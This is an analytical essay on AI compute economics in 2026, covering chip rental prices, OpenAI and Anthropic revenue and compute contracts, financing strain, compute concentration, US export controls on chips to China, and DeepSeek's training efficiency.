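Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, estimates that frontier models cost about 3 percent as much as a person on tasks of a length that the models complete half the time, and that this share hasn't risen as those tasks have become longer. Customers therefore have good reason to keep buying even when their bills rise, which helps to explain why providers can pay so much for chips.

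These changes have mixed effects for people who build AI later. Cheap tokens make existing AI affordable to use, but training a model requires chip-hours. Some efficiency gains reduce the cost of both using and training AI. Reinforcement learning, for example, requires running a model on many tasks, so a cheaper way of running models also makes part of training cheaper.

### When better efficiency raises demand

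If AI needs half as much compute per task, each task becomes cheaper and people run more of them, which offsets some of the saving. Economists call this the rebound effect. If people run more than twice as many tasks, total compute use rises, which is known as the Jevons paradox.

Whether greater efficiency raises or lowers compute use depends on the elasticity of demand. Suppose efficiency doubles, chip prices stay the same, and the price of a task falls by half. With an elasticity of −0.5, customers want 1.41 times as many tasks, and total compute use falls by 29 percent. With an elasticity of −1, they want twice as many, and compute use doesn't change. With an elasticity of −1.5, they want 2.83 times as many, and compute use rises by 41 percent. In that last case, AI that finds more efficient code or training methods would push chip rents up.

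*Photons = Tokens* (2026) claims that AI is in this last situation and that each tenfold fall in cost enlarges the market more than tenfold. That implies an elasticity stronger than −1, but the paper doesn't measure it. 世界新聞網 mentions the same effect as one explanation for rising rents.

Growth in use after a price cut doesn't by itself show that the lower price caused it. Big price cuts in AI often come with a better model, which people would use more even at the old price. A clean measurement needs prices to change while quality stays the same. Zhu found, for 56 models in 2025, that quality-adjusted prices fell faster when he gave more weight to the most-used models, as one would expect if customers look for good value. But someone who switches models doesn't necessarily use more AI overall, so the finding is little evidence about total demand.

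### How much new supply would bring prices down

Demand can also grow because AI becomes more useful. Suppose customers would want twice as much compute at the old price, supply grows by 50 percent, and the elasticity of demand is −1. Customers then want 2/P times the old quantity, where P is the new price as a multiple of the old one. Supply is 1.5 times the old quantity, so P is 2/1.5, or about 1.33, and the price rises by a third even though supply has grown.

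More generally, if demand at the old price grows by a factor d and supply by a factor s, the price changes by a factor of (d/s)^(1/e), where e is the elasticity without its minus sign. The price in the example would rise by 78 percent with an elasticity of −0.5, and by 15 percent with an elasticity of −2. Whatever the elasticity, supply would have to double to keep the price the same.

Demand for AI compute has been growing faster than supply, and the same formula gives a rough idea of how fast. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If it tripled again while rents rose by half, and the elasticity was −1, demand at the old rents would have to be 4.5 times as large.

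### A shortage or a lasting break?

How long prices stay high matters most for the builder with $1 million. If prices rise 50 percent once and the old trend then resumes from the higher price, the 4.8-year wait grows by only about three months. If they rise 50 percent a year for two years before the trend resumes, the wait becomes 5.8 years. It would reach 10 years only if prices kept rising at that rate.

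Investment will probably end the shortage. Memory makers are earning far more from almost the same number of chips, which gives them and potential competitors a strong incentive to build factories. Buyers are already economizing, and demand could also fall much faster than it rose. Investors grew nervous about AI spending in October, and the shares of heavily indebted cloud companies fell sharply. If those companies could no longer borrow to buy chips, prices might drop before many new factories opened.

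But the makers may not want to end the shortage quickly. In January, TrendForce described them as keeping output disciplined, and only a few companies make most of the world's DRAM, with Samsung holding 37.8 percent of the market by revenue. They may remember that building factories when prices are high can lead to a glut. AI could also keep improving faster than companies can build factories. If each new generation of models makes a chip-hour worth more, demand might have grown again by the time a factory opens.

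The shortage could therefore last for several years. But a permanent break would also require additional compute to remain as valuable to the largest buyers as to small ones, however much the largest already own.

In a simple example, a large buyer and a small buyer compete for 101 chips. The nth chip is worth 100/n to the large buyer and 1/n to the small one. At a price of 1, the large buyer buys 100 chips and the small buyer buys 1. If factories double production to 202 chips, the price falls to 0.5 and each buyer gets twice as many.

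Now suppose the large buyer has powerful AI and can get a value of 1 from every additional chip. When production doubles, the large buyer takes 201 chips, the small buyer still gets 1, and the price doesn't fall, so building more factories no longer helps the small buyer.

Better algorithms would still help the small buyer, if it can get them. But if the large buyer's AI kept getting better, each chip would become more valuable to the large buyer, and the rising price of chips would cancel part of the small buyer's gain.

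The events of 2026 don't meet this condition. Cloud companies outbid phone makers because AI pays better than phones, but that doesn't show that the ten-millionth chip is worth as much to a cloud company as the first. Small customers could still rent H100s, though at higher prices. The steep cost of small benchmark gains also suggests that extra compute has diminishing returns today. Those returns might stop diminishing if powerful AI could do almost any job, but even then the price of its work would probably fall as it did more.

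### How compute prices affect spending on safety

Expensive compute slows careless developers, but also makes safety work more expensive. Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and a co-author have modeled this trade-off, and *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarizes their results. In their model, each developer divides its spending between performance, which helps it compete, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster.

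When all developers are alike, cheaper compute makes them safer only if an equal increase in spending on safety and performance raises safety more than performance. Suppose doubling both budgets makes a system twice as capable, but the more capable system needs three times the safety spending to be equally safe. Cheaper compute would then increase the danger, and a price rise would reduce it. Nobody knows whether real AI systems behave this way.

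In the model, a developer with an overwhelming lead can devote more to safety. A small lead can be worse than none, because those behind may give up some safety to catch up. A modest subsidy therefore usually does more good if it goes to the leader rather than a follower. Helping the most careful developer can backfire if its rivals respond by taking more risks.

The shortage of 2026 resembles a subsidy for companies that signed long-term contracts before prices rose. Under the model, this would improve safety if it left those companies far ahead of their rivals, but could worsen it if the rivals were still close. The summary doesn't recommend trying to improve safety through the general price of compute. It describes discounts for developers that pass a safety audit as more promising, because they reward safety directly.

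## AI revenue and who owns compute: OpenAI, Anthropic and the cloud companies

AI chips became more expensive to rent in 2026, yet OpenAI and Anthropic kept signing contracts for more of them. Better models had brought in more customers, and the companies paid for more compute with the revenue and with money from investors who hoped revenue would grow. Cunningham and colleagues model this loop in general terms. Both companies have published enough for outsiders to trace where the money goes and who ends up owning the chips.

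### What the two companies earn

A run rate is a company's recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so it is higher than annual revenue while the company is growing. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of about $9 billion, but its revenue for the year was $4.6 billion, up from $386 million in 2024, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets mega-IPO before US Thanksgiving holiday* (2026).

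| Date | OpenAI run rate | Basis | Anthropic run rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $6 billion | Company | About $1 billion | Company |
| End of 2025 | Over $20 billion | Company | About $9 billion | Company |
| February 2026 | Over $25 billion | Press report | $14 billion | Company |
| April 2026 | – | – | Over $30 billion | Company |
| May 2026 | – | – | Over $47 billion | Company |
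| July and August 2026 | Over $40 billion | Unnamed sources | $65 billion | Unnamed source |
| September 2026 | About $50 billion | Press report | About $71 billion | Company |
| October 2026 | – | – | About $81 billion | Company |

Most of the Anthropic figures come from the company itself. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* collects its announcements up to April, *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) reports the May announcement, and Goel, in *Inside Anthropic's mega $64 billion IPO*, takes the autumn figures from the company's stock market filing. OpenAI's figure for 2024 comes from Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). Its later figures are less reliable. The News International's *OpenAI annualized revenue hits $25 billion milestone amid global adoption surge* repeats a report by The Information, and Financial Express'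 *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates* repeats one by Bloomberg, whose sources asked not to be named.

OpenAI's annualized revenue in September 2026 was about $50 billion, not the almost $70 billion that was widely reported. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Nears $70 Billion Amid Enterprise Growth* (2026) repeated the higher figure on September 29, citing an Axios report that revenue was up 70 percent since the start of the quarter. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) explains that investors had heard about the 70 percent growth and applied it to the $40 billion reported in August. The corrected figure implies that the growth started from about $29 billion in July.

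Even correct revenue figures for OpenAI and Anthropic aren't quite comparable. When a customer spends $100 on Anthropic's models through another company's cloud, Anthropic counts all $100 as revenue, then pays for the compute and gives the cloud company a share. Before 2026, OpenAI counted only $20 of a similar sale of its own models and didn't pay for the compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

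Anthropic's revenue growth is slowing from a very fast pace. Revenue rose about 2.5-fold from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, to $11.6 billion. In the third quarter it rose another 46 percent to $17 billion, based on figures in Investing News Network's *Anthropic Starts Marketing Shares Ahead of IPO* (2026).

### From revenue to compute

OpenAI's data centers drew 0.6 gigawatts of power at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its revenue run rate was about $10 billion per gigawatt in both years. OpenAI also needs compute to earn revenue, so the steady ratio doesn't prove that revenue paid for the compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers and half for research and training. OpenAI expects to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 spending.

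Anthropic's compute costs grew more slowly than its sales. In the first half of 2025 it spent about $2 on compute and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue. A year later it spent 55 cents, or $8.95 billion in total, according to figures in International Business Times' *When Is Anthropic's IPO?*. But in the third quarter, an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million. The company mainly blamed expensive compute rented on short contracts, so the chip shortage was already raising its costs.

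Anthropic had signed most of its main compute contracts before that quarter began:

| Capacity | Owner or supplier | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 gigawatts | Amazon | Over $100 billion over ten years |
| 5 gigawatts of TPUs | Google and Broadcom | Price not announced |
| Over 1 gigawatt of TPUs | AI XPV Platform, a financing company | Five-year lease |
| Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 | SpaceX | Up to $15 billion a year until May 2029 |
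| Azure cloud services | Microsoft | $30 billion |
| Planned data center capacity | Nscale, a small cloud company | $45 billion |

The Amazon terms and the end date of the SpaceX contract come from the investor newsletter Augment Pulse. Anthropic has committed to spend a total of about $900.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Jagran Josh's *Anthropic IPO 2026* (2026). That equals eleven years of revenue at October's rate. One equipment lease alone will cost $125.2 billion over five years.

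OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and has added Google and Amazon. It has told investors less about the individual contracts, but it internally forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Some of its future suppliers have yet to complete a data center. One of them, SB Energy, which is majority-owned by the Japanese investment company SoftBank, has contracts that could bring in $430 billion, largely from OpenAI, but it needs $174 billion to fulfill them.

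### Owning chips, renting them and deciding their use

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes Anthropic's lease of more than a gigawatt of TPUs, which shows how many companies can have a claim on the same chips.

1. Investors led by the asset manager Apollo agreed to lend $34.5 billion to AI XPV Platform, which exists only for this deal.
2. AI XPV Platform buys the chips as they arrive and leases them to Anthropic for five years. It repays the investors from the rent.
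3. Broadcom, which profits from each TPU that Google deploys, guarantees most of the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange for someone to sell the chips.
4. Five other groups of companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centers for the chips. The cloud company Fluidstack rents the buildings and supplies the space to Anthropic, and Google covers part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying.

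AI XPV Platform owns the chips, but Anthropic decides what runs on them as long as it keeps paying. Lenders charged 5.75 percent on $24 billion of debt that Broadcom guarantees and 8.5 percent on $4.5 billion that it doesn't. AI XPV Platform must also repay the guaranteed debt first, which helps lower its rate, so the guarantee itself saves at most 2.75 percentage points, or $660 million a year on the $24 billion.

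A company that rents chips doesn't always control how they are used. When Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, OpenAI may be unable to switch those chips to research. Companies that own chips don't always use them for frontier AI either. Google rents about half of its machine-learning compute to cloud customers or uses it to serve them, and Meta uses much of its own to choose which posts and advertisements to show people. Epoch AI's ownership figures count rented chips as belonging to the cloud company, so it is hard to tell from them who trains the best models.

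### How the world's chips are divided

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter. An earlier version of the estimate put the five companies' share at about two-thirds, up from 60 percent. The share rose in both versions, but its exact level is uncertain.

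The division of compute by user looks different from the division by owner. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025. The shares are based on an assumed 16 million H100-equivalents running worldwide, out of about 20 million sold.

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
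| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The five developers together used about 38 percent of the running chips, assuming chips take three months to install. If installation takes six months, only about 12 million chips were running and their share was about half. The rest went to smaller AI companies, recommendation systems, biology, robotics and many other uses.

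OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025, so its share has been rising. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, puts the stock's longer-run growth at 3.3 times a year. If a developer starts with share s and grows by a factor g each year while the world's stock grows by w, its share after t years is

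s × (g/w)^t.

If the world's stock of compute grows 3.3-fold a year, a developer that starts with 5 percent of it and grows fivefold a year would have 5 × (5/3.3)², or about 11.5 percent, after two years. It would have 40 percent after five years, and soon after seven it would need more compute than exists. Everyone else would also gain compute for a while. After two years, they would hold a smaller share of a stock almost 11 times as large, so they would have about ten times as much compute as before. Rising concentration therefore stops a later builder from getting chips only when the leaders outbid that builder for chips it could otherwise afford, as they did to some extent in 2026.

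### What can stop the loop

Better models may not bring in more money if rivals offer something similar. OpenAI has already cut prices on some models to compete with cheaper ones. Demand is hard to predict, and developers often have to buy compute before they know how much their customers will want, as Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains. Suppose a developer rents compute for $60 that could serve $100 of demand. If customers spend only $50, the developer loses $10. If they would have spent $150, it earns $40 and turns away $50 of demand. Anthropic bought too little compute at first, and its paying customers ran into usage limits and outages. In its filing, it now warns investors of the opposite risk, that it will owe many of its payments even if demand falls short.

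The supply of AI chips also limits how fast developers can grow. A developer's compute can grow faster than the world's total only if its share rises. Epoch AI calculates that OpenAI and Anthropic could go from a fifth of the total to about four-fifths in five years if their compute kept growing a third faster than the world's. After that, quadrupling their compute each year would require spending on AI chips and data centers to more than double each year, starting from about $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. Otherwise, the two companies' compute growth would slow to the pace of chip production, though AI progress could continue through better chips and research.

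The money for new data centers could also run out. Analysts expected about $730 billion of AI capital spending in 2026, up from the $485 billion they forecast in January, according to The Next Web (2026). The five big cloud companies' capital spending has been growing by about 70 percent a year, and the cash from their operations by 23 percent. Epoch AI projected that their capital spending would exceed this cash around the third quarter of 2026. After that, they can keep increasing spending by borrowing or selling shares. The Decoder reports that Alphabet, Google's parent, has already raised $85 billion from share sales. All five companies remain profitable, partly because accountants spread the cost of a data center over its useful life.

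Lenders have to guess what a new data center will earn. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. Repaying that in five equal yearly payments at 6 percent interest would take $11.9 billion a year. OpenAI's run rate at the end of 2025, about $10 billion per gigawatt, wouldn't quite have covered this, even before paying for staff and electricity. Buildings last longer than five years, so the real payments would be lower, but a lender still has to expect revenue to grow. Anthropic's revenue did grow. If the company has 5 to 6 gigawatts at the end of 2026, as some outsiders forecast, its October run rate would be about $15 billion per gigawatt, up from about $6 billion a year earlier.

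At 18 percent interest, the yearly payment would be $16 billion, only about a third more than at 6 percent, because most of the money repays the loan itself. Halving the expected revenue would therefore hurt more than tripling the interest rate, and a lender who no longer expected the revenue wouldn't lend at either rate.

### The market strain of October and November 2026

In October, investors began to doubt the revenue, or at least the borrowing. CoreWeave's shares lost almost a quarter of their value in one week, and one of its bonds fell to a price that suggested a serious risk of default. Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays, rising costs* (2026), which draws on Financial Times coverage, reports that SB Energy and the data center developer Firmus delayed or shelved plans to go public, and that analysts at Bernstein considered only about 35 percent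 of planned US data center capacity credible. It also reports that at least 47 large projects were delayed, withdrawn or refused during the year, for reasons that included power and local opposition as well as money.

Shares in Nvidia, Oracle and CoreWeave fell after OpenAI's run rate was corrected from $70 billion to $50 billion, even though OpenAI had lost no customers and its revenue was still growing very fast. The fall showed how closely these prices depend on expected revenue. OpenAI also postponed its own listing, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave safety concerns as the reason.

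In October, prospective investors had talked of valuing Anthropic at $1.8 to $2 trillion. In November the company went ahead with a share offering at $70 to $78 a share, which valued it at up to $1.4 trillion. Strong demand raised the final price to $83. Seven companies, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, also planned to buy $26 billion of its stock. Several of them sell chips or cloud services to Anthropic, so some of their money is likely to come back to them as payment for compute.

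The relief didn't last. On November 25, days after trading began, Anthropic's shares fell 5.6 percent, leaving them well below $83, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*. The yield on CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 reached almost 18 percent, and insurance against a default by Oracle, Alphabet, SpaceX or CoreWeave cost more than ever before. Dell's shares fell 7.2 percent even though it had just raised its forecasts. Reuters also mentions worries that the midterm elections would bring tougher rules for AI and data centers.

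These events could mean that AI has reached a financing limit. The plans need much more borrowing. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the $34.5 billion TPU loan as the start of a program for more than 20 gigawatts through 2028. At the same price, the chips alone would cost roughly $700 billion. Nebius, another small cloud company, says its planned 5 gigawatts would cost about $250 billion, of which it has raised about a fifth. If lenders refuse to supply the rest, compute will grow more slowly no matter how good the models are.

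The fall in share prices could also be a temporary correction, and it doesn't cancel loans that investors have already committed. Epoch AI argued in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate constraint, because investors had lent nearly $50 billion for a plan that Anthropic announced when its revenue run rate was below $9 billion. Anthropic's revenue has since grown about ninefold. Chips also kept arriving during the strain. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters.

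The evidence so far suggests that financing limits weaker borrowers more than frontier developers. Anthropic raised tens of billions of dollars in the same weeks that bond investors were demanding 18 percent from CoreWeave. But Epoch AI's example predates the worst of the strain and relies on guarantees from Broadcom and Google. The cost of insuring against an Alphabet default has risen, which suggests that even such guarantees have become less reassuring, although the insurance may still be cheap in absolute terms. New loans without a guarantee would be a better test than share prices.

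If small cloud companies can't borrow and the largest can, ownership of compute will become more concentrated even while its total growth slows. Contract terms could concentrate it further. Anthropic can leave its $45 billion agreement with Nscale if Nscale misses its financing or delivery deadlines, so if Nscale has trouble raising money, it could lose the customer that justified the loan. But if many cloud companies went bankrupt, later builders might be able to rent their chips cheaply.

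### What spreads compute more widely

Small clouds are the largest force against the concentration of compute. Nscale had 25,000 advanced AI chips running in August 2026. Even if each is as powerful as two or three H100s, that is at most about a tenth of the roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents at the Amazon data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has since overtaken New Carlisle as the largest data center. Nscale plans to run nearly 500,000 chips, which would put it in the same class as these sites. But small clouds spread the ownership of chips more than their use, because they also rent chips to the leading AI companies. Anthropic is Nscale's largest known customer, and OpenAI is one of CoreWeave's largest.

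Public computing programs aim to give researchers and small companies compute that they couldn't otherwise afford. In *Computational Power and AI*, Vipra and Myers West (2023) describe early plans for such programs, including a British plan to spend £100 million. At the 2025 price of $26,000 per chip, that would buy fewer than 5,000 H100s, less than 1 percent of New Carlisle. In the years before their report, the largest academic model had used 1 percent as much training compute as the largest industrial one. Vipra and Myers West also criticize the original proposal for a National AI Research Resource in the United States, because the government would have paid the big cloud companies for compute, giving researchers more to use without changing who owned it.

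Builders without a data center could pool chips over the internet, but chips training one model have to keep exchanging parameters. A model with 10 billion parameters, stored in two bytes each, takes 160 seconds to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. If each training step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange parameters after every step, the chips are idle 94 percent of the time. That falls to 14 percent if each site trains its own copy for 100 steps before they average the results, but the copies diverge between exchanges, so the training may work less well.

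This method works at modest scale. In 2024 the startup Prime Intellect used it to train INTELLECT-1, a model of that size, on up to 112 H100s across three continents, less than a five-thousandth of New Carlisle's compute. The run took about 6 × 10²² operations. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶, or roughly 8,000 times as many. Later projects may have narrowed the gap, but frontier developers can use the same method to connect their own data centers, with far faster links.

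Running a finished model is much easier to spread among many owners than training one. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20b has about 21 billion parameters, which take up around 11 gigabytes at four bits each, so it can run on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. Larger open-weight models need servers, but the best of them matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities. Personal computers still add little to the computing power a later builder could use for training. If a home computer had a tenth of the computing power of an H100, it would take 7 million of them to equal the New Carlisle data center. The owners of those computers could each use a capable model without asking a cloud company, but the company that trained it could run far more copies and train the next one.

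## Chip export controls and China's AI developers

Companies have competed for compute mainly with money, but governments can decide by law who may have it. Since October 2022, the United States has required a license to send the best AI chips to China and has refused most applications by default, according to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026). As AI became more valuable, US officials extended the controls to chipmaking tools, fast memory and finally renting chips in other countries.

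### What the United States has restricted

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes most of these rules.

| Date | Change | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licenses for advanced chips and chipmaking tools going to China | Military use |
| October 2023 | Same rule for more chips, and for Chinese companies' foreign branches | Closing loopholes |
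| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: licenses for AI chips worldwide and for the parameters of closed models | Keeping advanced AI from malicious actors |
| April 2025 | License for Nvidia's H20, lifted in July | Possible use in Chinese supercomputers |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case approval of Nvidia's H200 for China | Strengthening American technology companies |
| November 2026 | Licenses for data centers that rent many chips to Chinese companies | Stopping evasion |

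The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarized the early rules in *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* and the 2025 rule in *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

The 2022 export rule covered only chips that both calculated fast and exchanged data fast with other chips, so Nvidia sold China a version of its H100 with slower links, called the H800. After the 2023 rule banned the H800 too, Nvidia designed the H20, which calculates much more slowly.

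The Diffusion Rule never took full effect. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). BIS also suspended another rule for a year, which had extended its controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies (BIS, 2025).

The largest reversal came on December 8, 2025, when President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into law. It sets a limit of 21,000 on total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations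 per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The newer B200 is well above the limit. Sellers must certify that sales to China will not make any American customer wait longer, and they may send China at most half as many units of a product as they ship to US customers.

According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, Trump said selling H200 chips to China would support jobs and benefit taxpayers. BIS said the rule was needed to maintain American technological superiority, which had also been an argument for refusing such sales.

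### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could still rent them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, partly to serve customers in China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The November 2026 rule requires a license for chips in any data center that provides more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. That is about the performance of 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

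BIS now claims that such rentals have been illegal since 2023. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not an export. WilmerHale also sees signs of a split inside the government, because BIS described the rule as written by the Treasury and the National Security Council.

Under the same rule, buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license unless they belong to a US-based company, and buyers in the United Arab Emirates need one except for deals among pre-approved companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). An American cloud company can therefore build in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one can. This gives the United States more control over foreign data centers, but it also adds a legal obstacle for later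 builders with no ties to China.

Congress may tighten the controls further. On December 3, 2026, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three bills to the annual defense bill, according to The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips. The MATCH Act would restrict chipmaking tools from the Netherlands and Japan. Both chambers still had to pass the package. A year earlier, Nvidia had successfully lobbied against a similar measure that would have given American buyers priority for scarce chips.

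### Why a few countries can cut off supply

| Step | Leading suppliers | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google | United States |
| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Other chipmaking tools | Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |
| Manufacture | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |

US law claims authority over many foreign products made with American technology, so chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan can need an American license. The controls work best when US allies agree to them. The MATCH Act would have the administration negotiate with allies first, then impose the restrictions whether or not they agree. An earlier draft would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China, but legislators softened this to a requirement that ASML get permission.

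### How much compute China has

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips made in China. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 11 percent, measured by electrical power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has 2.8 million H100-equivalents (90 percent range 1.8 to 4.8 million), or about an eighth of the world total, a figure that also includes chips Chinese companies rent abroad. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that data on verified Chinese systems are lower bounds, because China publishes little about them.

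Smuggling is the largest uncertainty in chips physically located in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, about a third of China's total, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two methods:

- The first adds up known cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The median assumption is that investigators detect a quarter of it.
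- The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the amount each one sells, then adds chips that bypass these sellers.

The two medians are 530,000 and 700,000. Both depend heavily on guesses about what journalists and prosecutors missed, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Trade records add some independent evidence, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

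Legal sales have been much smaller than the licenses allow. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the United States approved the sale of 879,000 AI chips to China, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). If all of them had arrived and each was about as powerful as an H100, they would have increased the stock of AI chips inside China by almost half. But a US official testified in July that very few had shipped, and Nvidia has since stopped sending H200s. The Chinese government has also restricted purchases, limiting imports of the H20 after the US lifted its controls on that chip in 2025.

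Chinese chips don't yet make up for the chips that export controls block. Huawei's Ascend 910C comes close to Nvidia's H100 in computing power, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles*, but Huawei can't make many of them. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Huawei's large data center in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of xAI's Colossus 2. Chinese developers are also slow to switch to domestic chips because training needs mature software and fast links between chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that Chinese hardware is behind on both.

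### DeepSeek and the claim that scarcity drives efficiency

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, is the usual example of a company that became efficient because it lacked chips. It trained DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

One of DeepSeek's methods was mixture-of-experts. V3 has 671 billion parameters, most of them in small networks called experts. For each token, the model uses eight of the 256 experts in a layer, so only about 37 billion parameters are active. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for V3's 14.8 trillion tokens. That is an eighteenth of what the run would have taken if every parameter had been active for every token. The experts are on different machines, and moving tokens between them takes time, especially on chips with slow links. DeepSeek therefore sent each token to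 at most four machines and had the chips move data while they were calculating.

Another method, latent attention, saves memory when the model generates text. A Transformer stores numbers about every earlier token so it doesn't have to recalculate them. Ordinary attention in a model of V3's shape would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. V3 compresses these to 576, about 57 times fewer, so the chip reads much less from memory at each step and can serve more users at once. Other developers already had simpler ways to reduce this storage, so DeepSeek's advantage over them was smaller than 57-fold.

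DeepSeek's technical report puts the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 each. This covers pre-training, an extension to longer texts, and the final stages of training. It leaves out earlier research, failed experiments, data, staff and the purchase of the chips. At $26,000 each, the 2025 price of an H100, 2,048 chips would cost about $53 million.

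V3's efficiency was impressive but not far from the general trend. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released 21 months earlier, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, six times as many as V3. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the compute needed for a given capability falls about sevenfold in 21 months. V3 was also better than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek was probably somewhat ahead of a trend of threefold gains per year, though not necessarily ahead of a tenfold one.

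A shortage of chips probably influenced which improvements DeepSeek looked for, especially those that reduced communication between chips. But Google researchers published the modern form of mixture-of-experts in 2017 without facing a shortage, and OpenAI used it in gpt-oss-20b. Developers with plenty of chips also want to save compute, since they can use what they save to build a better model. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* likewise argues that China still lacked compute after DeepSeek's success, particularly for running models.

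DeepSeek has disclosed less about its later training. It built R1, its reasoning model, by further training V3, and put the cost of that stage at $294,000. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a successor on Huawei chips, run into technical failures and gone back to Nvidia. A US official told Reuters in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, which would have required smuggled or rented hardware. The public can't check this claim. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported that V4-Pro, a later model, can run on Huawei's chips (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*), but that doesn't show which chips DeepSeek used to train it.

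Under the new rental limit, a Chinese company could rent 750 H100s without a license and repeat V3's training in about five months. Grok 4's training run would take more than 60 years at the same speed per chip. The limit therefore allows companies to train models with older capabilities but prevents frontier training, unless a company can secretly combine chips from several data centers.

### What the gap between models can show

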